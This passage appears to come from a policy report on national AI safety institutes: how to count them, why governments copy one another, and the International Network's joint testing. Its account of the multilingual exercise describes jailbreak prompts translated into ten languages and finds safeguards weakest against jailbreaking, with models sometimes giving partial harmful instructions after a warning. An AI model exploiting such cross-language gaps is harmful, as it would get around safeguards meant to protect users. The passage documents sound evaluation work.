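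The other four jurisdictions did not clearly fit the first-wave model. The EU's AI Office had regulatory powers and a much broader remit. France put more weight on innovation. Singapore and Canada seemed close to the model, but too little information was public to be sure.

The study named three challenges:

- **Specialisation.** An institute that concentrates on advanced models may neglect bias and fairness, or the country's competitiveness. Some critics added that developers can game tests, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects on the people who use it.
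- **Redundancy.** Institutes may repeat the work of standards bodies or of each other. The researchers suggested that countries could specialise, with Japan and the Netherlands, for example, working on the governance of computing hardware.
- **Closeness to industry.** Besides the risk to an institute's impartiality, voluntary testing might reduce governments' appetite for binding rules.

Canada and South Korea opened their institutes within weeks after the study's publication, and France has since replaced the evaluation centre that the study described with INESIA. The British and American bodies both took new names in 2025, and the Cabinet Office was still using the British one in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The researchers had also suggested that a second wave might combine safety with innovation and AI's benefits. Germany partly fits this description,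 since its institute will assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks.

The institutes' lack of regulatory powers has lasted better. Germany gave its institute a non-regulatory mandate, and Australia has proposed a separate regulator. Myuhng-Joo Kim, the head of the South Korean institute, described it in July 2026 "not as a regulator but as a sherpa".

### Does China have one?

In 2024, the nearest Chinese equivalent was the Chinese AI Safety Network, which brought together several organisations already working on AI safety. Some analysts, including Marta Ziosi and colleagues at Oxford, treated it as comparable to a safety institute. Araujo and colleagues left it out of their list of seven because it had weak links to the government and no Chinese-language website. They also could not tell whether the projects on its English website came from the network or were work its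 members would have done anyway.

The disagreement is about what an institute is for. An association of research organisations could give foreign scientists someone to talk to, but links to officials matter much more if the purpose is to inform and advise the government. The same questions apply to the China AI Safety and Development Association, another body of this kind, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025.

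China has no clear AI safety institute, but the state still addresses AI safety. By 2024 TC260, a standards committee rather than a national coordinator, had published guidance on testing what generative AI produces. The guidance covered discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets, but also "incitement to [...] overthrow the socialist system". In it, the committee also told companies to pay attention to longer-term risks, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, but did not require specific measures.

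### How many are there?

The number of national AI safety bodies depends on what counts as one. The table below applies four rules. The first is whether the body's current official name contains both "safety" and "institute". The second is whether a government has charged it with evaluating advanced AI or studying its risks. The third is whether it belongs to the International Network, according to the list in the British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026). The fourth is whether it has staff at work, including staff on loan.

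| Jurisdiction | Name | Function | Network member | Working staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No |
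| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenya | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **7** | **11** | **10** | **10** |

Counting by name leaves out Britain and the United States, which started the trend, but includes India, whose institute has not opened. It gives a total of seven, the same as the number of jurisdictions in the 2024 study, but only Japan, Canada and Singapore are on both lists.

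Counting governments by network membership or by working staff gives ten either way, but Kenya counts only by membership and Germany only by staff. Membership is easy to check, but it shows that a government takes part in international work, not that it can test a model. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul agreement but were not on the network's 2026 membership list, while Kenya was on the list but had not signed the agreement. The staff count would fall to eight without Australia and Germany, whose institutes were still being built up in 2026.

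Governments choose names for many reasons, so the best way to count how many have taken up the role is by what their bodies do. The number of bodies with working staff is a better measure of how much testing they can do. Announcements are a poor guide to either adoption or testing capacity. For example, in 2025 Kore and Dhawan listed Germany, Brazil and Israel in a second wave of emerging institutes, but Germany did not formally decide to create one until 2026.

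### Where there are few or none

All the bodies with working staff are in rich countries. In Africa, only Kenya belongs to the Network. Digital Watch reported that Kenya had announced an initiative similar to an institute, but gave no budget, host or opening date. Kenya's seat lets its officials hear about new testing methods and comment on shared guidance. But Kenya has no testers of its own, so it has to rely on other countries to find out whether a model is safe for Kenyans to use.

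No Latin American country is a member of the Network. Brazil announced an institute at the Paris summit in 2025, but Kore and Dhawan described its focus as environmental applications, which is different from testing advanced models for danger. Brazil has put more effort into legislation.

Even a modest institute is expensive for a small state because it needs scarce specialists. Singapore handled the cost by using a centre it had already funded. Small EU members can leave testing of general-purpose models to the AI Office, but they still have to name national authorities under the AI Act. The Takshashila Institution's 2025 review found that only three member states had designated both required kinds of authority. Southeast Asian countries have a regional guide on AI governance and ethics, whose development Singapore led, but it does not give them the capacity to test AI systems.

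Many other governments have a voice on AI mainly through the United Nations, which includes far more countries than the Network but usually works more slowly. Araujo and colleagues suggested that smaller countries could also share staff and equipment through regional institutes. Kore and Dhawan wrote in 2025 that the Network had a programme to help create such hubs in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. The British institute did not mention this programme in its account of the Network a year later, so the programme may not have got far.

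## Why does one government copy another?

Between April 2023 and June 2026, ten national governments and the European Union announced bodies to test advanced AI or study its risks. The later ones may have copied the earlier ones, or each government may have reacted independently to the same technology. The reason matters to anyone who wants more countries to create such bodies, because a government that follows respected peers will want to know which countries already have one, while a government that learns from evidence will want to see results. Araujo and colleagues thought AI safety institutes might be the first institutional model in AI governance that several governments had adopted in a similar shape, but they did not study why.

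Political scientists have studied why governments copy one another's tax reforms, smoking bans, investment treaties and many other policies. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett 2006), which opens a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, describes four ways policies can diffuse from one country to another. Diffusion differs from convergence, in which policies become more alike for any reason. Gilardi (2016) pointed out that convergence can prompt a study of diffusion but is not what the study is about.

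### Four mechanisms

**Learning** occurs when evidence from elsewhere changes officials' beliefs about what works. In the most rational version, they begin with a rough estimate of how likely a policy is to succeed and revise it as new evidence arrives. Simmons and colleagues caution that learning can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Officials have little time, so they may look only at a few famous successes. They may also respond to evidence selectively. In a study of rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s, Lee and Strang found that governments responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy but largely ignored evidence that bigger public sectors helped it.

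If learning drove the spread of AI safety bodies, governments would create them after existing institutes had published useful results, and fewer would do so after failures. Officials' internal papers would discuss what those institutes had found. Governments would also copy the parts that worked and leave out the rest.

**Emulation** occurs when a government adopts a policy or institution because respected peers have it, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) calls this imitation and compares it to a child jumping off a garage roof because an older brother did. A child who avoids a hot stove after seeing somebody touch it is learning instead. Governments can imitate even when they lack the means to follow through. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Chang, which found that many countries ratified international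 labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in the developed ones.

If emulation were at work, governments would be more likely to follow earlier adopters that had high status or close ties to them. The new bodies would have names and launch statements similar to those of earlier ones, their founders would show little interest in results, and some of the bodies would exist only on paper.

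**Competition** occurs when a government acts to avoid losing something, usually investment or exports, to a rival. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found that developing countries were much more likely to sign an investment treaty once their closest economic competitors had signed one. Competition can also delay a policy, as when a city hesitates to ban smoking in restaurants because diners could go to the next town. In AI, governments could compete for a developer's new office or for influence over international rules. Institutes would then spread among countries competing for the same thing, and governments would expect a benefit fairly soon.

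**Coercion** occurs when a powerful state or organisation changes a weaker government's incentives. Simmons and colleagues argue that to demonstrate coercion, a researcher must identify who applied the pressure, show that they wanted the policy, and find the channel through which the pressure worked. A loan condition is the clearest example. In a softer version, large countries settle on a standard that smaller ones would lose too much by ignoring. If coercion spread AI safety bodies, most adopters would be governments that depended on a country or lender that wanted them to have one.

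These mechanisms overlap in practice. When an official has time to study only two foreign institutes, both in countries she admires, her learning is hard to distinguish from emulation.

### The standard test

Researchers usually test for diffusion with a yearly adoption model. They take every government that has not yet adopted a policy and estimate its chance of doing so that year. Once a government adopts the policy, it drops out of the data. A simple version of the model is:

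log-odds of adopting = baseline + national traits + c × share of peers that have adopted

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Using log-odds lets researchers add up the different influences while keeping the resulting chance between 0 and 100%. National traits might include wealth or the size of the AI industry. The number c measures how strongly adoption by peers is associated with adoption at home. If governments decide independently and the model includes everything else that matters, c should be about zero.

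As an invented example, suppose a country has a 5% chance of creating an AI safety institute in a given year when none of its peers has one, and that c is 2. Its starting odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. When half of its peers have an institute, the log-odds rise by 2 × 0.5 = 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.72, to 0.143, and raises the chance to about 12.5%. If all its peers had one, the chance would be about 28%. Over five years, even moderate influence makes a large difference, since the country has a 23% chance of creating an institute at 5% a year and a 49% chance at 12.5% a year.

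The share of a country's peers that have adopted depends on who counts as a peer. All six of Italy's fellow members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, have a body that tests advanced AI or studies its risks. The share is therefore 100% if Italy's peers are the G7, but only about 5% if they are all members of the United Nations. A high share raises the chance of adoption but doesn't guarantee it, since Italy still has no such body.

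Shipan and Volden used a fuller version of this model to study smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They covered restrictions in government buildings, restrictions in restaurants and limits on young people's access to tobacco, and they had a separate measure for each mechanism:

| Mechanism | What they measured | Result when tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living under other cities' restrictions | 10 percentage points more raised the odds of adoption by 49% |
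| Imitation | Whether the nearest bigger city had the restriction | A city was three times as likely to adopt if it did |
| Competition | People in nearby cities without the restriction, relative to the city's own population | A typical increase (one standard deviation) cut the odds by 33% |
| Coercion | Whether a state law forbade cities to make their own rules | Such a law cut the odds by 94% |

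Testing all four mechanisms together reduced the estimated effect of imitation by more than half. Much of what had looked like copying the nearest bigger city was learning from cities across the state. A study of AI institutes that measured only whether a country followed Britain could also mistake learning for imitation.

Shipan and Volden also used timing to distinguish the mechanisms. They expected imitation to be quick, because a city that wants to resemble another does not wait to see how the policy turns out. When they looked at what other cities had done two years earlier, the imitation estimate fell by nearly half, while the estimates for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. They also found that larger cities learned more from others and imitated less, probably because they had more professional staff.

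Shipan and Volden's measure of learning records how many people already lived under a policy. This captures the opportunity to learn, but not whether any official looked at the evidence. They defended the measure on the grounds that smoking restrictions had proved effective and that cities rarely repealed them. Nobody can yet say that AI safety institutes have proved effective, so if the same model found a large c for them, emulation could explain it just as well as learning.

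### Earlier national bodies

National offices for gender equality give some idea of how AI coordinators might spread, because both try to influence the work of every ministry. *Transnational Networks and Policy Diffusion* (True and Mintrom, 2001) modelled the yearly adoption of these offices across 157 countries from 1975 to 1998. It concluded that international networks, especially those of the women's movement, had helped the offices to spread. This does not settle whether governments were persuaded by evidence or wanted to meet a new international expectation, since networks can spread both evidence and expectations.

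Regulatory agencies have spread widely too. *The International Diffusion of Competition Laws* reports that around 20 countries had laws against monopolies and cartels in 1980, and more than 100 did by 2006. Many of these countries also set up independent authorities to enforce the laws. These counts alone don't show why the laws spread, and the paper treats all four mechanisms as possible explanations.

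Policies often spread along an S-shaped curve, with a few early adopters, then a rush, then a levelling off. AI safety bodies have gained eleven adopters in just over three years, and it is too early to tell whether they are at the start of such a curve or will level off once most rich countries with an interest in advanced AI have one.

### What the AI cases suggest

AI safety institutes resemble one another in name and function, which fits both emulation and learning. The name is the more useful clue, because a government that wants to test AI models needs people to do it but doesn't need to call them an AI safety institute. Australia and Germany chose this name after the British and American bodies had dropped it in 2025, so they were not simply following the leaders' latest choice. They may have wanted a name that foreign officials and companies would recognise, since the Japanese, Canadian,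 Singaporean and South Korean institutes still used it.

The timing of announcements points more towards emulation. Several governments announced their institutes around the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris summits, and Araujo and colleagues noted that the first two were key occasions for such news. A summit gives a government that wants to be seen among the leaders a valuable audience of peers. But ministers often save good news for a big event, so the date of an announcement may be weak evidence of when or why they made the decision. Australia and Germany, meanwhile, announced their institutes on domestic occasions.

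Ten of the Seoul agreement's eleven signatories now have a testing body, and India is the only other government to have announced one. This is weaker evidence of peer influence than it appears, because seven of the signatories had already announced their bodies by the end of the summit. Of the other four, France, Germany and Australia followed and Italy has not. Governments that planned to create an institute were also more likely to sign, so the agreement may have recorded their intentions rather than changed them.

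Most governments committed to creating an institute before the existing ones had much to show. Japan founded its institute three months after Britain turned its taskforce into one. By September 2024, eight of the eleven jurisdictions had announced a body, but the Centre for Future Generations found little public work beyond the British evaluations and the drafting of codes of practice. These governments could not have known whether such bodies made AI safer.

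Rivalry probably played a part as well. The Centre for Future Generations thought that each country's wish to shape international AI governance according to its own vision had encouraged others to set up institutes. Unlike in ordinary economic competition, these countries are competing for influence, which is hard to measure and may take years to gain. An institute gives a government experts to send to technical meetings, but Kenya has a seat in the International Network without a known institute, so a government can join the talks without paying for one. Rivalry explains why large countries wanted their own experts better than it explains why every member would need an institute.

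Little public evidence points to coercion. Unlike a lender that attaches conditions to a loan, Britain and the United States had no obvious way to make Japan or Canada found an institute. Their influence was more plausibly indirect. They built the first institutes and hosted the early meetings, so others had to decide how to fit in. The European Commission, for example, gave its AI Office the extra duties of a safety institute.

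### Emulation or learning?

Emulation explains the bodies announced in 2023 and 2024 better than learning from results does, because there were so few results to learn from. The early adopters also had close ties, since they met at the same summits and several belonged to the G7.

But governments could learn something before the institutes had published much. By early 2024 they could see how quickly the British taskforce had attracted experts, which was evidence that a government could build such a team, though not that the team would reduce risk. Some AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal, but other governments may have heard similar things.

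The differences between institutes also suggest that officials did more than copy. A government that had thought about its own needs might convert an existing centre, as Singapore did, or combine staff from several organisations, as France did. But reusing existing centres or staff is also a cheap way to gain the status of having an institute, so these differences are only modest evidence of learning.

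The evidence for learning is stronger among later adopters. When Australia and Germany announced their institutes, the British institute had published far more work, and both governments had been able to watch the network operate for some time. If imitation usually happens quickly, as Shipan and Volden found for cities, it is a weaker explanation for institutes announced eighteen months and two years after the Seoul summit. But this inference rests on only two countries, and both had promised at Seoul to support institutes. Slow budgets or a change of government could also explain the delays.

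### The common-shock objection

The main objection to all these accounts is that governments may have reacted separately to the same shock. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and more capable models soon followed. Any government that was paying attention might have decided it needed people who could test these models, even if Britain had done nothing.

Some of the history supports this objection. The EU's plans for an AI institution and Singapore's centre both predated the British taskforce, so neither can have begun by copying Britain. Germany's difficulty getting access to Claude Mythos also gave its government a reason to act that had little to do with what other governments did.

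The news about ChatGPT explains the timing better than the choice of institution. It reached almost every government, and they could have responded with a licensing authority, a parliamentary inquiry or more money for universities. Many of Britain's close partners chose a technical institute without regulatory powers, which suggests that the British example mattered. But they might have made the same choice without it if a lack of technical knowledge seemed the most obvious problem and a testing team the most obvious solution. They also had the money and experts to set one up, which poorer countries lacked.

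Simmons and colleagues accept that shocks matter, but argue that other countries' decisions affect how each government chooses to respond. In their view, demonstrating diffusion requires showing that domestic conditions alone cannot explain the timing. Shipan and Volden gave each year its own baseline, which removes any change that affected all cities equally. This works less well when many governments adopt a policy within a few months, or when the shock is stronger in some countries than in others. A powerful hacking tool, for example, may seem more urgent to a government with many exposed companies.

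Two papers from 2026 show how hard it is to identify diffusion in AI policy, even with much more material. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) examined public lists of the AI systems that government agencies use. The data included 8,368 records from 72 countries. The paper compared which of 23 kinds of information each list asked for, such as a system's purpose or its legal basis, and scored the similarity of each pair of lists from 0 to 1.

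Lists begun around the same time were not clearly more alike, as they might have been if governments had borrowed from the lists their peers were creating. Pairs begun within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for other pairs, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.184). Lists from the same region did not form clear groups either. The two most similar lists came from Chile and Colombia, but the next most similar pair was Mexico's list and a European one.

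Das and Guha warn that similarity alone does not prove that one government borrowed from another. Governments may face the same administrative problem, or have only a few terms for describing an AI system. AI safety institutes may resemble each other without borrowing, since any body that tests advanced models is likely to study hacking and biological risks. A government can also borrow an idea and change it so much that the result no longer looks similar, so the lack of a clear pattern does not rule out diffusion.

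The other paper, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), covers national AI strategies, which many more governments have adopted. Faveri and Bhasin searched 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had published one. They analysed 74 national strategies available in English, along with three regional ones.

| What the strategy includes | National strategies, out of 74 |
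|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Governments agreed most on research and a general commitment to ethics, and much less on steps that would limit what they or companies could do. Fewer than 30 strategies, for example, encouraged public consultation or focused on legislation. This pattern fits emulation, because a government can mention ethics to show that it shares its peers' values and then do little about it. It also fits a common shock, since almost any government that wanted to benefit from AI would support research.

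Faveri and Bhasin concluded that agreement among the strategies grew faster after 2020, but their evidence for change over time is weaker than their evidence for what the strategies share, because they counted how often each theme appeared per year and the number of strategies varied from 3 in 2017 to 18 in 2019. They also left open what caused the similarities. In Africa, where national strategies matched the regional one most closely, they suggested that governments with little capacity used the African Union's strategy as a template. That would be diffusion, but they did not check how officials wrote the documents.

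### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Internal documents would be the most direct evidence. Das and Guha list several kinds of proof that one government influenced another, including borrowed templates, technical assistance, shared professional networks and records of officials' design decisions. For AI institutes, researchers could request the briefings that ministers read before they decided. A briefing that analysed what British tests had found would suggest learning, one that mainly listed which G7 countries already had an institute would suggest emulation, and one that dealt only with a new model's dangers would suggest a common shock. Officials also write briefings to justify choices that ministers have already made, so interviews and early drafts would also help.

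A yearly adoption model could test the same explanations across countries, but it would have to measure more than the share of peers with an institute. It would need data on what the institutes had achieved, such as serious faults that developers fixed because of their tests, and on ties between governments, competition for AI investment and dependence on powerful partners. Achievements should matter most if governments copy by learning, and ties to prestigious adopters should matter most if they copy by emulation. Shipan and Volden had more than 32,000 observations, one for each city, year and type of restriction. With only eleven adoptions, a model of AI institutes cannot reliably separate four mechanisms, let alone the effects of wealth and a national AI industry.

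With so few cases, researchers could learn more by comparing similar countries that faced the same technology but had different contact with the early adopters. They might match governments that attended the Bletchley summit with others of similar wealth and technical ability that did not. If the attendees were much more likely to create an institute, a common shock could not easily explain the gap. But hosts tend to invite governments that already care about the subject, so researchers would have to account for each government's earlier work on AI.

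Governments' reactions when an early adopter changes course could also help explain why they copy one another. Gilardi notes that researchers can study how abandoning a policy spreads, just as they study how adopting one does. The British and American name changes in 2025 offer a small test. Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea kept "safety" in their institutes' names, which suggests that they do not automatically follow the leaders. A stronger test would be whether they also keep their institutes' budgets and access to models if the British or American body loses its own.

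## What do national bodies learn from one another?

National AI safety bodies mostly learn test methods from one another. They have run tests together, agreed on guidance and used one another's software. There is much less evidence that they learn from one another how to organise or fund an institute. A government's support for its own institute does little for institutes elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from the International Network, whose ten members in July 2026 were the same ten that founded it in 2024.

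### From Seoul to San Diego

The Network began as a loose promise. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published, ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They listed possible steps, such as sharing information about models' risks, monitoring incidents and creating tests together. They set no budget, deadline or rules for membership.

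Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the same summit. That September, she and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed Kenya as the last founding member, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Their list did not include Germany or Italy, although both had signed the Seoul statement.

The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Their *Mission statement* (2024) set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion, or helping countries at all levels of development to take part. Each of the four promises includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members could decide how much to share. Governments and philanthropies also committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's fact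 sheet on the launch (2024). That total seems to count only one year of South Korea's contribution of $1.8 million a year for four years.

In early December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, dated 9 December, states that members confirmed the change at a meeting in San Diego the week before. Hersey and Yoo's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (2025) reported the news in the trade press a day earlier.

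The change is easy to misdate because some older documents now carry the new name. For example, an Australian government page about a joint test dates from February 2025 but uses the new name, apparently because officials updated it in June 2026. The members also explained their new focus in a joint text from February 2026, so a reader could date the change two months late.

### A joint test, step by step

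By November 2026 the members had published three joint testing exercises:

| Exercise | First public account | Led by | Models tested | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, made-up claims, performance in several languages |
| Multilingual | February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Whether safeguards hold in ten languages |
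| Agents | July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Two models in the fraud and data-leak tests | Fraud, leaks of sensitive data, hacking |

The multilingual exercise best shows how such a test works. Developers do much of their safety work in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Malay. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine of the Network's ten members as participants, all but the United States. It names Singapore as the leader, while the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Japan and Britain as leaders too.

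The teams worked in five steps:

1. **Choosing prompts.** They took 699 English prompts from three existing collections. Of these, 251 were attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, known as jailbreaking. The rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.
2. **Translating them.** People and machines translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, though some languages had only part of the set.
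3. **Running the models.** Singapore put the prompts to both models in all ten languages, using its own testing software, Moonshot. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups.
4. **Scoring the answers.** A third AI model acted as a judge, deciding whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators from the institutes then scored the answers in their own languages, following a guide that Singapore had written.
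5. **Comparing the scores.** The teams calculated how often the judge and the humans disagreed. If they disagreed on 70 answers out of 700, the discrepancy rate would be 10%. The human verdict counted in the published safety figures.

The models gave acceptable answers more than 80% of the time in one case and more than 60% in the other. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest for intellectual property. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

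These figures are rough, because most languages had a single test run and few annotators. The teams also found that people are an imperfect standard for checking a machine, since annotators disagreed on borderline answers and sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same answer again. Some translated prompts kept English names or referred to Japanese media figures, so they did not test quite the same thing in every language. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended not to refuse bluntly, which could make their refusals harder to recognise.

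During the multilingual exercise, the teams added a "not applicable" category for answers that fitted neither label. Afterwards they recommended rewriting prompts for each culture, trying different judge models and running tests more than once. The later agent exercise used two judges instead of one, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The change fits the advice about judge models, though the organisers may have had other reasons.

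All the models named in these exercises are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. This made it easy for several countries to take part, but it gave the Network as a whole no practice in checking a model before its release.

### Who does the testing?

The experience that members gained from the exercises varied. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, while others mostly supplied translations, test tasks or human scoring. The EU's AI Office was unusual because it ran tests that others had designed.

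Kenya contributed more than might be expected of a country without a well-documented institute. It began by annotating answers, and in the agent exercise Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, for which the report credits them as co-authors. Adan and colleagues, who call the Kenyan participant an AI Safety Institute, found no record that it ran a model itself. They accept that this does not prove Kenya couldn't, but a team that has never run a test from start to finish will probably find it harder to repeat one alone.

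### Other channels

Bilateral agreements are older than the Network. According to CSIS, the American and British institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024, and Britain also formed partnerships with Canada and France. The same month, the EU and the United States agreed that the AI Office and the American institute would develop evaluation tools together, according to the Atlantic Council (2024). Two governments that trust each other can probably share more sensitive results than ten can, but disputes about other issues can disrupt their cooperation. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* (2025) reported that the United States paused a wider technology deal with Britain in December 2025 because it wanted progress in trade talks.

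Secondments could pass on skills that are hard to write down, such as how to tell when a software fault caused a model to fail a test. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI website, calls staff exchanges crucial but gives no examples. Without examples, readers cannot judge how much institutes have learned this way.

Shared software is easier to trace. Britain's institute produces a testing tool called Inspect, and Singapore has Moonshot, which also contains the prompts from the multilingual exercise. The Network's first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), lists both tools as sources of ready-made tests. A study of leaks by AI agents, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), cites both Inspect and the Network's agent exercise. A citation is modest evidence of influence because it doesn't show how much of the method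 the researchers reused.

The newest channel dates from 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of the AI Security Institute to other countries. His office linked the offer to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, when he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under the compact, developers would be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. People would also have to be able to intervene when an AI system goes wrong.

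The offer could most help governments that have no testers of their own. However, the announcement names no recipient, budget or start date, and it does not mention the Network. Britain may also be unable to share what it knows about unreleased models, because it depends on American companies and the American government for access to them.

### What travels, and what doesn't

Three different things could pass from one national body to another: test methods, organisational design and political backing.

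The evidence that national bodies learn from one another is strongest for test methods. Japan and Australia ran tests that Singapore had prepared, and nine members scored answers or contributed in other ways under a common plan. The Network's guide draws heavily on a NIST document, so American methods have spread even though the United States is not on the participant lists for the two later exercises. The guide also advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements, as the multilingual teams had done.

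This is better evidence of shared work than of lasting change. To show that one institute had learned from another, we would need evidence that its own tests improved because of the other's work, and the published reports rarely cover that. The guide also excludes tests of safeguards and of AI agents, the subjects of the two most recent exercises. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the British AISI.

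The evidence that national bodies learn **organisational design** from one another is weaker. The institutes resemble one another, but that could be because they copied each other or because they were responding to the same technology. The Network's guidance covers how to test a model, but not how to pay specialists, negotiate access or protect an institute's budget. Officials may discuss these things in private, but members have kept very different arrangements.

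**Political backing** hardly seems to spread from one country to another. Burnham strongly supports the British institute, yet in September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities had judged them secure. The administration reversed this in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* described the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. Narayan was confident that the institute could test the next models but warned that Britain must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

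Political caution may spread more easily than support. The Network dropped "safety" from its name after its British and American members had dropped it from theirs, which suggests that the preferences of two powerful governments shaped the group, though not the name of every member.

### The criticisms, two years on

The criticisms from CSIS and *Safer together* appeared shortly before the San Francisco meeting. Since then, members have done the most about the Network's unclear goals and the least about its narrow membership.

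CSIS pointed out that the Seoul statement did not define what the members wanted to achieve or how they would work together, and asked for priorities, products and timelines. The mission statement set broad priorities, which narrowed to the science of evaluation with the 2025 change of name. In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Five months later they completed their guide, and the Singaporean, Canadian and French bodies each wrote about one of the open questions.

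The Network now has a clearer but modest purpose. Some of what its members agree on is basic, such as that an evaluation needs a clear objective. Joint testing also appears to have slowed. The members published three exercises in about eight months, then none in the next sixteen.

CSIS also wanted the Network to explain how it differed from the many other international groups working on AI. That distinction is still unsettled. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (July 2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposed linking the Network to the UN's scientific panel on AI.

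**Uneven capacity.** *Safer together* named differences in resources as an obstacle to cooperation and suggested that institutes could specialise. In practice, Singapore has become a leader on multilingual testing, and Australia and Canada led the work on a research agenda for AI-generated content. France's INESIA has published advice for evaluators with little time, money or computing power, but the Network has no known fund to help poorer members run tests. Adan and colleagues argue that wider access can deepen dependence if the same few institutes keep control of the methods and equipment. The British offer carries this risk too, unless it includes training other countries' staff to test models themselves.

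**No secretariat.** *Safer together* wanted a central office to organise meetings, manage admissions and raise money. It compared three ways to provide one:

- A rotating office would share influence among members but might lose experience at each handover.
- A permanent office in one country would be more stable but could favour its host.
- An office inside an organisation such as the UN or OECD would have wider legitimacy but could be slow.

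As the Network's coordinator, Britain is responsible for turning discussions into documents, and the guide appeared within eight months. But the official announcement mentions no dedicated staff, shared budget or term of office. The British institute also leads many of the tests, so the Network now relies on it for both administration and expertise. If the British government lost interest, the other members would have to replace both.

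**Narrow membership.** *Safer together* called for clear criteria for joining and more contact with regional groups such as the African Union. The Network had still not added a member by July 2026. Germany remained outside, and so did India, even though members had planned to meet at its AI summit that February. The Network invites outsiders to some meetings, and anyone can read its guide. A small group can agree on technical details more easily, but it is less able to claim that its methods suit the whole world.

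### What membership does for a weak body

Belonging to the Network can help an institute with few powers survive at home. Other governments need someone to invite, so a ministry has to choose a representative. The meetings and joint reports then give that person or team regular work, and an official who wants to close the institute has to explain who will represent the country instead.

The EU's AI Office is the clearest example of how an invitation to join the Network required a body that could take part, since the European Commission widened the office's remit when governments announced the Network. But the office did not immediately have the staff to carry out its new duties. More than 100 days after its launch, it still had no head for its AI safety unit, the Centre for Future Generations reported, whereas the American institute had filled a similar post within 74 days.

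A government can also take part in the Network's work without an institute, as Australia did. For the multilingual exercise, it used experts from five outside groups, including the national science agency's Data61 and the University of New South Wales. When officials later prepared to announce Australia's institute, they listed international engagement as one of the parts already in place. The Network had therefore given the future institute some of its first work, though there is no evidence that it led the government to create one.

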